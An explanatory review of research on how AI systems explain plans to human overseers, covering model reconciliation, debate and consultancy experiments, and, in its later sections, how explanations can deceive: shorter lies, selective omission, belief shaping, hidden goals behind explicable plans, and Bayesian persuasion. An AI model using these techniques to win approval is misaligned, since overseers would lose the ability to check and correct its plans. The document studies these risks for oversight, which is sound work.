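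A more recent dataset, ALMANAC, contains people's own reports of what they were thinking. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) put 50 people in pairs. In each pair, a guide had a map with a route on it, and a follower had to draw the route on a map that showed only the landmarks. They could communicate only by text. Afterwards, for each of their 2,987 messages and drawing actions, the participants chose labels for how clear the team's goal was, whether their partner had understood, and why they had acted as they did.

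Language models then predicted each person's next labels from the session's history, the person's earlier labels and a short profile. Each range covers both sessions in which the guide could see the follower's drawing and sessions in which the guide couldn't.

| Model and label | Guide | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: team goal | 35–41% | 68–72% |
| GPT-5.5: partner's understanding | 36–37% | 70–75% |
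| GPT-5.5: own reasoning | 29–32% | 59–60% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet: team goal | 45–48% | 68–75% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet: partner's understanding | 45–51% | 71–76% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet: own reasoning | 27–30% | 55–56% |

Always choosing the most common label would have scored roughly 57% for the team goal, 65% for the partner's understanding and 42% for the person's own reasoning, averaged over both roles. The models did only moderately better than that on followers and appear to have done worse on guides. Chen and colleagues suggest that guides were harder to read because they planned the route and monitored their partner without saying much about either. Overseers may be hard to read for a similar reason, since they have a result in mind and mention only part of it.

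Training on the dataset helped with followers' views but not much with guides'. A small trained model, Qwen3-4B, reached 81% to 88% on followers' view of the team goal, but only 37% to 51% on guides'. The labels record how people saw the collaboration but not which facts about a plan they had wrong, so they test only part of what reconciliation needs. The labels also depend on people's memory, although the researchers gave participants screenshots and recordings of what they had said during the task to help them remember.

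### A model that teaches its user

In agentic interpretability, an approach from Kim and colleagues, the language model builds a picture of the user while teaching the user about itself, so it doesn't need a full picture at the start. They give three defining features: the model offers help without being asked, the exchange takes many turns, and each side develops a picture of the other. The model's picture can be implicit, as when it remembers that the user doesn't know what gravitational waves are, or explicit, as an organised record of what the user understands and finds confusing.

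In one of their examples, a chess program has found a strategy no human player uses. The program works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability. Researchers could check whether the player has learned the strategy by asking them to recognise it in new positions. Teaching a strategy is more ambitious than giving a minimally complete explanation (MCE), which only has to justify one plan. It also addresses a case that reconciliation leaves out, in which the overseer has no word for the idea the plan depends on.

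No experiments have tested the proposal, and Kim and colleagues expect evaluation to be difficult. Each person's replies change what the model says next, so conversations will differ and methods will be hard to compare. They also note that models often cannot accurately explain their own behavior. A model could therefore infer its user's beliefs correctly and still teach them something false about itself.

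Because the approach suits cooperative models better than deceptive ones, Kim and colleagues recommend examining a model's internal workings instead for high-stakes uses such as checking for hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers altering parts of the network while the model explains what is happening. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it doesn't control. A model could also use a detailed picture of the user to manipulate them. Even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, that picture can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

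### What a wrong estimate costs

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023) point out in *PLEASE* that, in practice, an agent is likely to be fairly uncertain about a person's model. If it guesses wrong, its explanation can correct an error the overseer doesn't make and leave their real error uncorrected.

Suppose the coding agent assumes the overseer doesn't know that the billing software calls the function. The overseer does know, but wrongly believes an automatic test would catch any problem. When the agent explains about the billing software, the overseer learns nothing and still sees the rewrite as a needless risk. This mistake is fairly minor, because the overseer will probably object and mention the test.

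Overestimating what the overseer knows is harder to notice than underestimating it. Suppose an agent intends to warn its overseer but wrongly assumes they already know that the quick action deletes the logs. It doesn't mention the deletion, the overseer approves the plan, and nothing in the conversation reveals the mistake.

Errors also compound as the number of beliefs grows. If a system judges each belief correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get three beliefs right 51% of the time and ten beliefs right only 11% of the time. A conformant explanation covers every possibility, so it doesn't rely on the doubtful guesses, but it gives the overseer more to read.

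A system that is unsure whether its overseer knows a fact that could change their decision should usually state it, because a redundant fact usually takes only a few seconds to read, while a missing one can lead to a wrong approval. Before explaining anything, the system could also ask "What do you expect to be different after this runs?", which doesn't reveal the answer as "Are you aware that this deletes the logs?" does. But an overseer who assumes the logs will survive may not mention them, so the system would still have to state the deletion.

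## Do explanations help an overseer who cannot check the reasoning?

An overseer may be unable to tell whether a system's plan is good, even after the system has worked out exactly what the overseer believes and corrected every mistake that matters. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess position in which a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, moved the bishop to g5. Black then chases the bishop away with a pawn, and it retreats to e3. The pawn's move weakens the defence of Black's king, though the bishop's detour looks pointless. A few moves later White gives up its queen, and comes out ahead only because that pawn has moved.

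The grandmaster knew every rule and could see the whole board. If AlphaZero's move is the best one, the 2017 theory gives an empty explanation for it, because the grandmaster and AlphaZero have the same model of the game and there is no fact to add. The theory assumes that the overseer can plan as well as the agent, which is not true here.

### Three kinds of gap

Mechergui and Sreedharan note that a person and a system can differ in knowledge, in their ability to draw inferences, and in vocabulary. The coding agent that wants to rewrite a working function could run into any of these:

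- Knowledge: the overseer doesn't know that the billing software calls the function. One model update closes this gap.
- Inference: the overseer has read all the code but hasn't realised that two parts of it can sometimes write to the same record at once. No fact is missing, because this follows from what they have read. The agent can state the conclusion, but the overseer has to trust it or repeat the analysis.
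- Vocabulary: the rewrite depends on an idea the overseer has never met. The agent can't express the update until somebody teaches them the idea.

A model update therefore supplies only missing knowledge. That was mainly what players in the search-and-rescue game needed, since they could compare the routes by eye once their maps were right. The bishop move is harder to classify, because the grandmaster may not have calculated far enough, or may have lacked the idea that would have made the calculation seem worthwhile.

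### Giving the overseer less to work out

Planning researchers have mostly tried to close the inference gap by making the problem smaller. Sreedharan and colleagues describe one method, abstraction, which removes some facts from the planning model. For the Fetch robot, a simplified model might leave out everything about the arm and the torso. If the overseer asks why the robot doesn't just pick up the block and drive, the system puts back the smallest set of facts that rules this out. Here those are the facts about the arm, so the overseer never has to think about the torso.

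This method simplifies the model by removing facts, which removes obstacles, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one. An alternative that fails in the simplified model must therefore fail in the full one too, and the overseer can safely reject it without looking at the full model.

There is no such guarantee when the agent's plan looks fine in the simplified model, because the model may leave out what is wrong with the plan. If the model omits the system's logs, for example, an action that deletes them looks harmless. Abstraction is therefore better for showing that the overseer's alternative fails than for showing that the agent's plan deserves approval.

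A system can also compare its plan step by step with the alternative the overseer had in mind. If the overseer asks only why the plan leaves out a certain action, the system can give an example plan that includes it and show that this plan is worse. An example is easy to follow, but it doesn't prove that every plan with that action is worse, and the system chooses which example to show.

The system can also break up its explanation. It can explain how it reaches one subgoal at a time, or answer one question and then let the overseer raise another alternative. Each part requires less reasoning, but the overseer still has to put the parts together.

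There is no theory of how far to simplify. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that these strategies come from intuitions about what makes planning easier for computers, and that researchers are far from an accurate model of how well people reason. A planner can prove that an explanation fills the gaps in a person's knowledge, but it has no comparable test of whether the person can follow it. In their 2022 review, Zahedi and colleagues found that most research treated disagreement purely as a difference in knowledge, and described most of the work on differences in reasoning as being at an early stage.

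### Explaining in the overseer's own terms

Vasileiou and Yeoh adapt explanations to a person's vocabulary. Their program, PLEASE, uses an operation called forgetting, which removes a term from a set of logical statements but keeps everything that follows from them without it. The program works as follows:

1. Compute an ordinary reconciling explanation.
2. List its terms that are neither in the person's vocabulary nor in the conclusion.
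3. Try forgetting different combinations of these terms until the explanation is short enough.
4. If no combination works, go back to step 1 and try another explanation.

Suppose the agent explains c with four statements: a is true, d is true, d implies b, and a and b together imply c. The person knows the terms a and d but not b. Forgetting b merges the last two statements into one, "a and d together imply c". The explanation is now shorter, contains no unfamiliar terms and still implies c.

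But the shorter version also gives an overseer less to check. If the agent were wrong that d implies b, someone who knew what b meant could find the error in the longer version. The shorter version hides that step inside a rule the overseer has to accept as a whole.

Vasileiou and Yeoh tested PLEASE on 12 problems from four planning domains, with simulated people who lacked much of the agent's knowledge. In the standard setting, explanations were limited to 80% of their original length. The longest went from 85 statements to 68, still far too many for most people to work through. Producing it took about two and a half minutes, nearly all spent finding the original explanation.

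They also ran a study in which 120 people supervised an imaginary robot on a grid. The robot moved where it was told but also sent back some data, and then explained why. The researchers replaced some of the terms in the explanation with Greek letters and told each participant what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half of the participants received an explanation that used only the letters they knew, and the other half received the original. These are average ratings out of 5:

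| Letters explained | "Helped me understand": adapted / original | "Confident in my understanding": adapted / original |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.90 / 2.65 | 4.15 / 2.30 |
| Two | 4.45 / 2.60 | 4.30 / 2.65 |
| Three | 3.60 / 2.70 | 3.45 / 2.75 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last one for confidence. People's preference for explanations without undefined symbols is hardly surprising. As in the COMPASS study, the ratings measure only how well people thought they understood.

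### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Schut and colleagues addressed the vocabulary gap by searching AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and trying to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the program's internal activity. To find one, they compare the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it considered. If z⁺ₜ is its internal activity at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of the worse line, they look for the v that minimises

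‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

The constraint requires the pattern to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the worse one at every step. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, keeps the pattern simple. The team then looked for other positions where the same pattern separates the chosen line from a worse one and used these as puzzles.

The team tested whether the candidate concepts were useful by teaching them to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version on the puzzles. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did.

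Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, which came with no names or verbal explanations for the concepts, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

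The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions. Schut and colleagues point out that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and the examples may simply have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They did run such a comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

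The results are encouraging for teaching, but less so for oversight. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with the program. An overseer also has to recognise when the program is wrong, and none of the puzzles tested that. Even these grandmasters, who are in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles. Most overseers would start much further behind the system they supervise.

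### One adviser or two

An overseer who can neither follow the reasoning nor learn the ideas behind it has to decide how far to trust the explanation. Experiments on consultancy, with one adviser, and debate, with two opposing advisers, show how people make this decision. Consultants and debaters may say false things, unlike a planner that gives reconciling explanations, but a judge who can't check the claims has to decide how far to trust them in either case.

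Two recent studies tested both debate and consultancy with human judges who first answered without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a technology such as quantum computers or supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the technology, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

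| | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate helped in both studies, and consultancy did not. In the technology study, the debate group started with lower accuracy and so had more room to improve. With 80 people in one group and 92 in the other, the difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in how people changed their minds. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4 switched from right to wrong. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

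These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much people's accuracy depended on whether the consultant was right. If it argued for each answer equally often, about 40 of the 80 people disagreed with it at first. If people changed their answers only to match the consultant's, about 34 of those 40 did so. On these assumptions, people were right about nine times in ten when the consultant was right, and less than one time in ten when it was wrong.

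People judging COVID-19 claims were harder to sway, perhaps because they already had firm views. When the consultant disagreed with a judge's initial answer, average accuracy fell only from 62.8% to 58.7%. But among judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

In the technology study, consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68, but with more justification. Carro and colleagues pooled all the judgements people made after a debate but before any group discussion. Of these, 61% were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Combining judges also helped. Majority votes by groups of three were correct 43% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards. When people discussed a debate with one another, they became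 more confident but no more accurate.

Stronger consultants may make judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with more capable consultants. The judges' accuracy fell because those consultants were assigned the wrong answer half the time.

### Advisers that are usually right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is useful for testing, but people mostly use AI systems because they are usually right, which makes the remaining errors harder to notice. An overseer who accepts every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, without catching any errors. If the system improves to 95%, the overseer's accuracy rises to 95% too, still without catching any. Overall accuracy can therefore make an oversight method look effective when it adds nothing.

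*Confirmation bias* reports two studies of this situation. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to a 2023 version of GPT-4, which got 75% of the questions right. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight.

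In the second study, participants could search the web to check the model's long answers, and one group also received the model's guidance on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, after their research. Being able to check an explanation is not enough if people mainly look for support for what they have already been told.

The paper also reanalyses a 2022 experiment in which people with a chatbot's help outperformed both the chatbot and unaided people. The original researchers credited strategies such as cross-examining the chatbot. But on factual questions, people were less likely to answer correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. They may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the chatbot can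 correctly answer every question the overseer can.

### When the judge can check the criticism

The human studies mostly concerned facts that the judges didn't know. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested something closer to a pure inference gap, with language models as judges. A stronger model attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one, which could see the whole problem and the whole solution, decided whether each solution was correct.

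In the consultancy condition, the stronger model defended its own solution. In the debate condition, a critic also examined the solution and said whether it agreed. Unlike in the human studies, neither had to defend an answer it had judged wrong. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

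| Stronger model and judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change in score with a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking: without critic / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
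| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

For a sample of each judge's correct verdicts, the last column shows how often the judge worked something out for itself. Only the first three of the five judges benefited from a critic. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points, but still statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. The two judges that gained nothing often just summarised what the critic had said. Their critics were also no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more. The judges' ability to solve the problems themselves doesn't explain which of them gained, since Gemini 3 Flash could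 solve only one logic puzzle in eight and still gained a great deal.

The critic helped mainly when the stronger model was wrong. In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A model's defence of its own work made judges more willing to approve the work, whether or not it was correct. The critic gave judges something specific to test, such as an input that makes the program fail. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rounds of argument.

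Carro and colleagues found less consistent results when language models judged the technology questions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. These judges had no program to run or puzzle to work through, so they had to weigh one side's claims against the other's.

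### Facts, tests, proofs and critics

Model updates are enough when the overseer lacks facts, can confirm them independently, and can then judge the plan. The coding agent's fact about the billing software meets all three conditions.

An overseer who cannot check the reasoning needs something easier to check. A coding agent can provide a test that fails with the old function and passes with the new one. A mathematical system can write its proof in a formal language, so that a small, trusted program can check every step. Both still require judgement, because a test covers only the cases it includes, and someone has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim the overseer wanted to check.

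An opposing adviser is most useful for testing model reconciliation's central claim, that no better plan exists. Confirming this means ruling out every alternative, but a single better plan would refute it. An overseer who could never find that plan may still be able to compare it with the agent's. If a capable critic searches for a better plan and finds none, that is some evidence for the agent's plan, though not proof. For work such as designing experiments or planning research, a critic's objections may be nearly as hard to assess as the plan. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will help with such work too, but they tested only code and logic.

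People can also get a check wrong. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore depend on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If these rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 15% of the time and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. But a person who misunderstands a check may make the same mistake every time, so repeating it may add little protection.

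## How can model reconciliation be used to mislead?

An overseer who can't check a plan depends on an honest explanation, which reconciliation alone doesn't guarantee. A separate constraint limits the 2017 algorithm to true updates, and Chakraborti and colleagues noted that removing it would let a planner deceive people. Even with the constraint, a system can mislead people by choosing which true facts to state.

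### Dropping the truth constraint

After each edit to the overseer's model, the 2017 search tests whether the plan is now optimal in that model. The test doesn't use the agent's model, so false edits can pass it too.

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati call model reconciliation without the constraint a persuasion process. It takes the overseer's model and a plan, and produces any model in which that plan is optimal. It doesn't use the agent's model, so the plan doesn't have to be a good one. It can justify any plan that reaches the goal. If nothing else works, the agent can claim that every action in the plan has zero cost, so that no alternative can have a lower cost.

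Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that telling the truth is computationally easier than lying, because lying gives the agent more possible explanations to search. Suppose two models contain 50 statements each and share 45 of them. Each then has five statements the other lacks, and these ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 true explanations. An agent that could also deny any of the 45 shared statements would have 2⁵⁵ possible explanations, or about 36 quadrillion.

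This is weak protection, because a lie can be shorter than the truth. The search may have to test 10 single updates and 45 pairs to find a true explanation with two updates. It has to test at most 55 single updates to find a lie with one update, which is the same amount of work. The agent could also invent things that appear in neither model, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest large language models as a source of believable inventions.

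### A lie that is shorter than the truth

In one example from *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, a supervisor called Dave asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans a roundabout route through a pump room. Dave is puzzled, because the map shows a door from the engine room to the pool. The true explanation needs two updates because rubble in two places blocks the direct paths.

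The robot could instead claim that the door doesn't exist, or that rubble is blocking it. Either lie rules out every shorter route on Dave's map with a single update, so a program that only looked for the shortest explanation would choose the lie. People may also find lies more convincing. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

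The robot's route is the best one, so the lie leads Dave to judge this plan correctly. But the false belief that the door is blocked may later keep Dave from sending a rescuer through it. The lie also hides the robot's mistakes. If a faulty sensor had reported one of the heaps of rubble, Dave might have noticed the error in the true explanation, but could not notice it from being told that the door is blocked.

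### Silence about a false belief

A minimally complete explanation (MCE) corrects only the false beliefs that stop the plan from looking optimal. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that leaving the others uncorrected is the only kind of deception they discuss that nobody has to program deliberately, because it results from keeping explanations short. In their example, Dave later hears that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot then has to add that this area is blocked too.

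Here the missing fact supports the robot's plan. In the deleted-logs example, the missing fact would have led the overseer to reject the plan. Silence can also make a plan look optimal when it isn't even the best one for the agent's own goal. Suppose a delivery robot wants approval for the coast road:

| Route | Cost in the agent's model | Cost in the overseer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 5 | 5 |
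| New bridge | 4 | 6 |
| Tunnel | closed | 3 |

The robot truthfully says that the tunnel is closed, which makes the coast road look like the best route, but it doesn't mention that the bridge is cheaper than the overseer thinks. The 2017 definition excludes this case because it applies only to plans that are optimal in the agent's model. When the agent is a language model, nobody can look up the agent's model to confirm that the plan is optimal in it.

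A dialogue with the overseer may make the problem worse, because a system that asks what the overseer knows can use the gaps it finds to give a shorter explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this worrisome, though legitimate by the usual standards for explanations.

The system can also deceive without explaining anything, because an explicable plan can hide a different goal. In another version of the pool example, the robot follows the route Dave expects, climbs over the rubble and hurts its feet a little. Its real goal was to relax by the pool, but the best plan for that goal happens to match the best plan for taking the photo, so Dave sees nothing unusual and doesn't ask for an explanation.

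### Choosing the most persuasive true explanation

Several true explanations may tie for shortest. In the pool example, two pairs of updates justify the robot's route, but only one still does after Dave learns about the collapsed wall.

An agent could break such ties by choosing the explanation the overseer is most likely to accept. Suppose it has ten true explanations of a doubtful plan, and each has an independent 30% chance of convincing a particular overseer. An explanation chosen at random would succeed 30% of the time. An agent that could predict the overseer's reaction to each would succeed whenever at least one was convincing, which would happen with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Every statement it made would be true, and no explanation would be longer than necessary.

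Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether a system may exploit people's preferences in this way but leave the question open. *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a 2026 taxonomy of deception by language models, classifies selective use of real evidence separately from fabrication and omission.

### Shaping what people do

The same techniques can change what people do as well as what they approve. Suppose two people are searching a building after an earthquake, and one wants the other to search the right-hand side. Instead of discussing it, the first falsely says that an area on the left is "already explored" and clear, so the second searches the right. Planning researchers call this belief shaping.

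Here the agent works out which belief would lead the person to act as it wants, then creates that belief. A true statement might work too, such as a remark that nobody has searched the right-hand side yet. The agent doesn't need to make a plan look optimal, because there is no plan to explain.

An agent can also steer people without telling them anything. In another scenario, a searcher without a key needs to get through a locked door. The searcher blocks a teammate's path, which forces the teammate to unlock the door and take a longer route. Checking what an agent says would not detect this.

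### Reasons that played no part in the decision

A system can also give a true reason that it never used. A robot that planned its route one step at a time might explain the route by saying that the left and right sides of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. This is accurate and easy to understand, but the robot didn't plan in those terms. Sreedharan and colleagues write that one could regard any such after-the-fact reconstruction as a form of lie.

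This matters mainly when the overseer uses the explanation to predict what the robot will do next. If the robot actually avoids the area because of rubble, opening a connection between the two sides won't change its route, but an overseer who believed the explanation would expect it to.

### What people think of helpful lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, surveyed people about these behaviours. They recruited 147 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $1 each. Participants imagined a search-and-rescue team in a damaged building and rated, on a five-point scale, whether they agreed that each behaviour was "fine". There were three conditions:

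- 49 people imagined misleading a human teammate.
- 50 people judged a robot that misled its human teammate.
- 48 people imagined misleading a robot teammate.

| Behaviour | Example | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Falsely saying that an area is clear | Split between agreement and disagreement in all three conditions |
| White lie | Falsely saying that a door is blocked, to avoid listing every heap of rubble | Mostly favourable, with about 60% in favour when the listener was a robot |
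| After-the-fact abstraction | Truthfully saying that two parts of the building don't connect, although the planner didn't reason that way | With a human teammate, more than half in favour and 15% opposed, with more support in the other conditions |
| Steering by action | Blocking a path so that a teammate has to open a door | Mixed between people, with about 60% in favour when the teammate was a robot |

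The researchers then asked whether participants would still agree if the teammate was likely to find out. Opinions about belief shaping changed little, but white lies no longer had majority support except when the listener was a robot. Many people therefore seem to have accepted the white lie only because they assumed nobody would discover it.

Compared with when one person explained to another, support for after-the-fact abstractions was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation and about 20 points higher when a person explained to a robot. Participants were told in the question that the planner hadn't used this reasoning. Most people apparently don't need an explanation to describe how the system made its decision, as long as the explanation is true and useful, but an overseer who wants to predict the system's behaviour should require this.

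The extra tolerance in the overall results was mainly for lies told *to* robots, so those results don't show that people are relaxed about lying robots. When a robot misled a person, responses across all the scenarios were similar to those for one person misleading another. Opinions tended to cluster on either side of neutral, so an average would hide the disagreement.

The survey's scenarios were hypothetical, so no participant was deceived or faced the consequences. Participants imagined telling the lie or judged it from outside, but never imagined being lied to. They were also told that the behaviour improved the team's performance or explained the plan more effectively. People might answer differently if they learned that a system had lied to them and didn't know whether the lie had helped. Some of the wording was also confusing. In the scenario about blocking a path, participants were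 asked whether it was fine to give "untrue information", although the scenario involved no communication.

### The case for lying for the greater good

The case for allowing such lies is that a machine may have better sensors or more computing power than its human teammates. In an emergency, a full explanation could use up time or limited radio capacity, and a short lie might save lives. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that this can happen without anyone misunderstanding anyone's values. The system may lie because lying helps to achieve the team's goal, even when that goal is exactly right.

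They compare this with medicine. An ancient Greek text on medical conduct advised doctors to conceal most things from patients, because bad news had made some patients worse. In the 19th century, the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that patients should receive only as much truth as was good for them. Doctors can also relieve symptoms with placebos, which they know have no active ingredient.

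The same comparison with medicine raises several objections to deception. A patient who doesn't know the truth can't properly consent to treatment. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite a 2004 court case in which a surgeon was held responsible for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that they would have refused the operation. They also argue, following the philosopher Sissela Bok, that the harm from deception accumulates. Placebos work because patients trust their doctors, so they become less effective as people learn that doctors use them. Support for withholding information has fallen among both doctors and patients.

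The comparison with medicine also has limits. A doctor's greater authority is temporary because people expect treatment to restore the patient's independence, but people's relationships with AI systems generally have no such endpoint.

A well-meant lie also helps only if the system is right about the situation. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the system may have a faulty sensor or have overlooked something, and that people may forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie that goes wrong. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati recommend either avoiding such behaviour or getting people's consent in advance, and say that anyone who deploys it must show real benefits over repeated interactions.

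The objection about mistakes is decisive for oversight. Plans need an overseer's approval because the system may be wrong about the facts or about what people want. A system that lies to get a plan approved removes this check by treating its own judgement as correct, which is what the overseer was supposed to assess. Advance consent to brief or simplified explanations is easier to defend than advance consent to false ones.

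### Honest evidence that still misleads

A ban on false statements would not be enough. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask witnesses, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

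The prosecutor's best investigation always implicates a guilty defendant and also implicates three in seven innocent ones. These are the results for 100 defendants:

| | Implicated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the implicated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict only 30. The evidence is truthful, and the judge makes no error of reasoning and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions. But only the prosecutor benefits, because the judge gets 70 of the 100 cases right, the same number as if there had been no investigation and every defendant had gone free.

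An agent that chooses how to test its own work is in a similar position. Suppose 30% of a coding agent's changes are safe, and it picks tests that every safe change passes and three in seven unsafe changes also pass. An overseer who approves any change with at least a 50% chance of being safe will approve 60% of the agent's changes, half of them unsafe.

A stricter standard reduces the damage. If a share p of the agent's changes is safe and the overseer approves a change only when its probability of being safe is at least t, where t is higher than p, the agent can get at most p/t of its changes approved. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.9, that is one third of its changes, and only a tenth of the approved changes are unsafe. The overseer could also choose the tests, which would eliminate the agent's advantage if the tests were good enough.

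### When silence counts as bad news

The prosecutor designs the investigation before knowing the result. An agent that already knows the facts has more freedom because it can choose which ones to reveal, but its overseer can treat silence as a bad sign. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that this inference can force people to disclose everything.

A game from Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, shows how. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more when the guess is high. The reasoning goes as follows:

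1. If silence told the receiver nothing, the best guess would be the average, 3. Senders with a 4 or 5 would therefore report their numbers.
2. The receiver can now infer that a silent sender has 1, 2 or 3, and guesses 2. Senders with a 3 report as well.
3. A silent sender must now have 1 or 2, so the receiver guesses 1.5 and senders with a 2 report.
4. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to report, so the receiver takes silence to mean 1.

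Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any information that a salesperson withholds to be unfavourable. An overseer could apply the same principle by asking "Does this plan delete anything?" and rejecting the plan if the agent doesn't answer. An agent with a harmless plan would then have good reason to answer.

The result depends on several conditions:

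- The sender always has the information, and the receiver knows this. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list this condition. If the sender might not know, the receiver may give it the benefit of the doubt, and Jiang (2025) notes that company managers can then hide bad news.
- Disclosure costs little or nothing.
- The receiver can verify what the sender discloses.
- The sender knows what the receiver will regard as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how disclosure can break down when the audience's preferences are uncertain.
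- The receiver knows what the sender could have disclosed and is sceptical enough when it doesn't.

The last condition did not hold in a laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues. Participants played 45 rounds with changing partners and took both roles, but didn't learn the results of each round. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed too high, and senders took advantage by withholding low numbers and some middling ones. Telling receivers the average of the disclosed numbers made no difference, but telling them how often senders had disclosed each number improved their guesses and led senders to disclose more.

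Something similar might work for AI systems. An independent tester who knew all the relevant facts could publish how often a system had disclosed minor, moderate and serious problems with its plans. Overseers would then have some idea of how much to infer when the system disclosed no problems.

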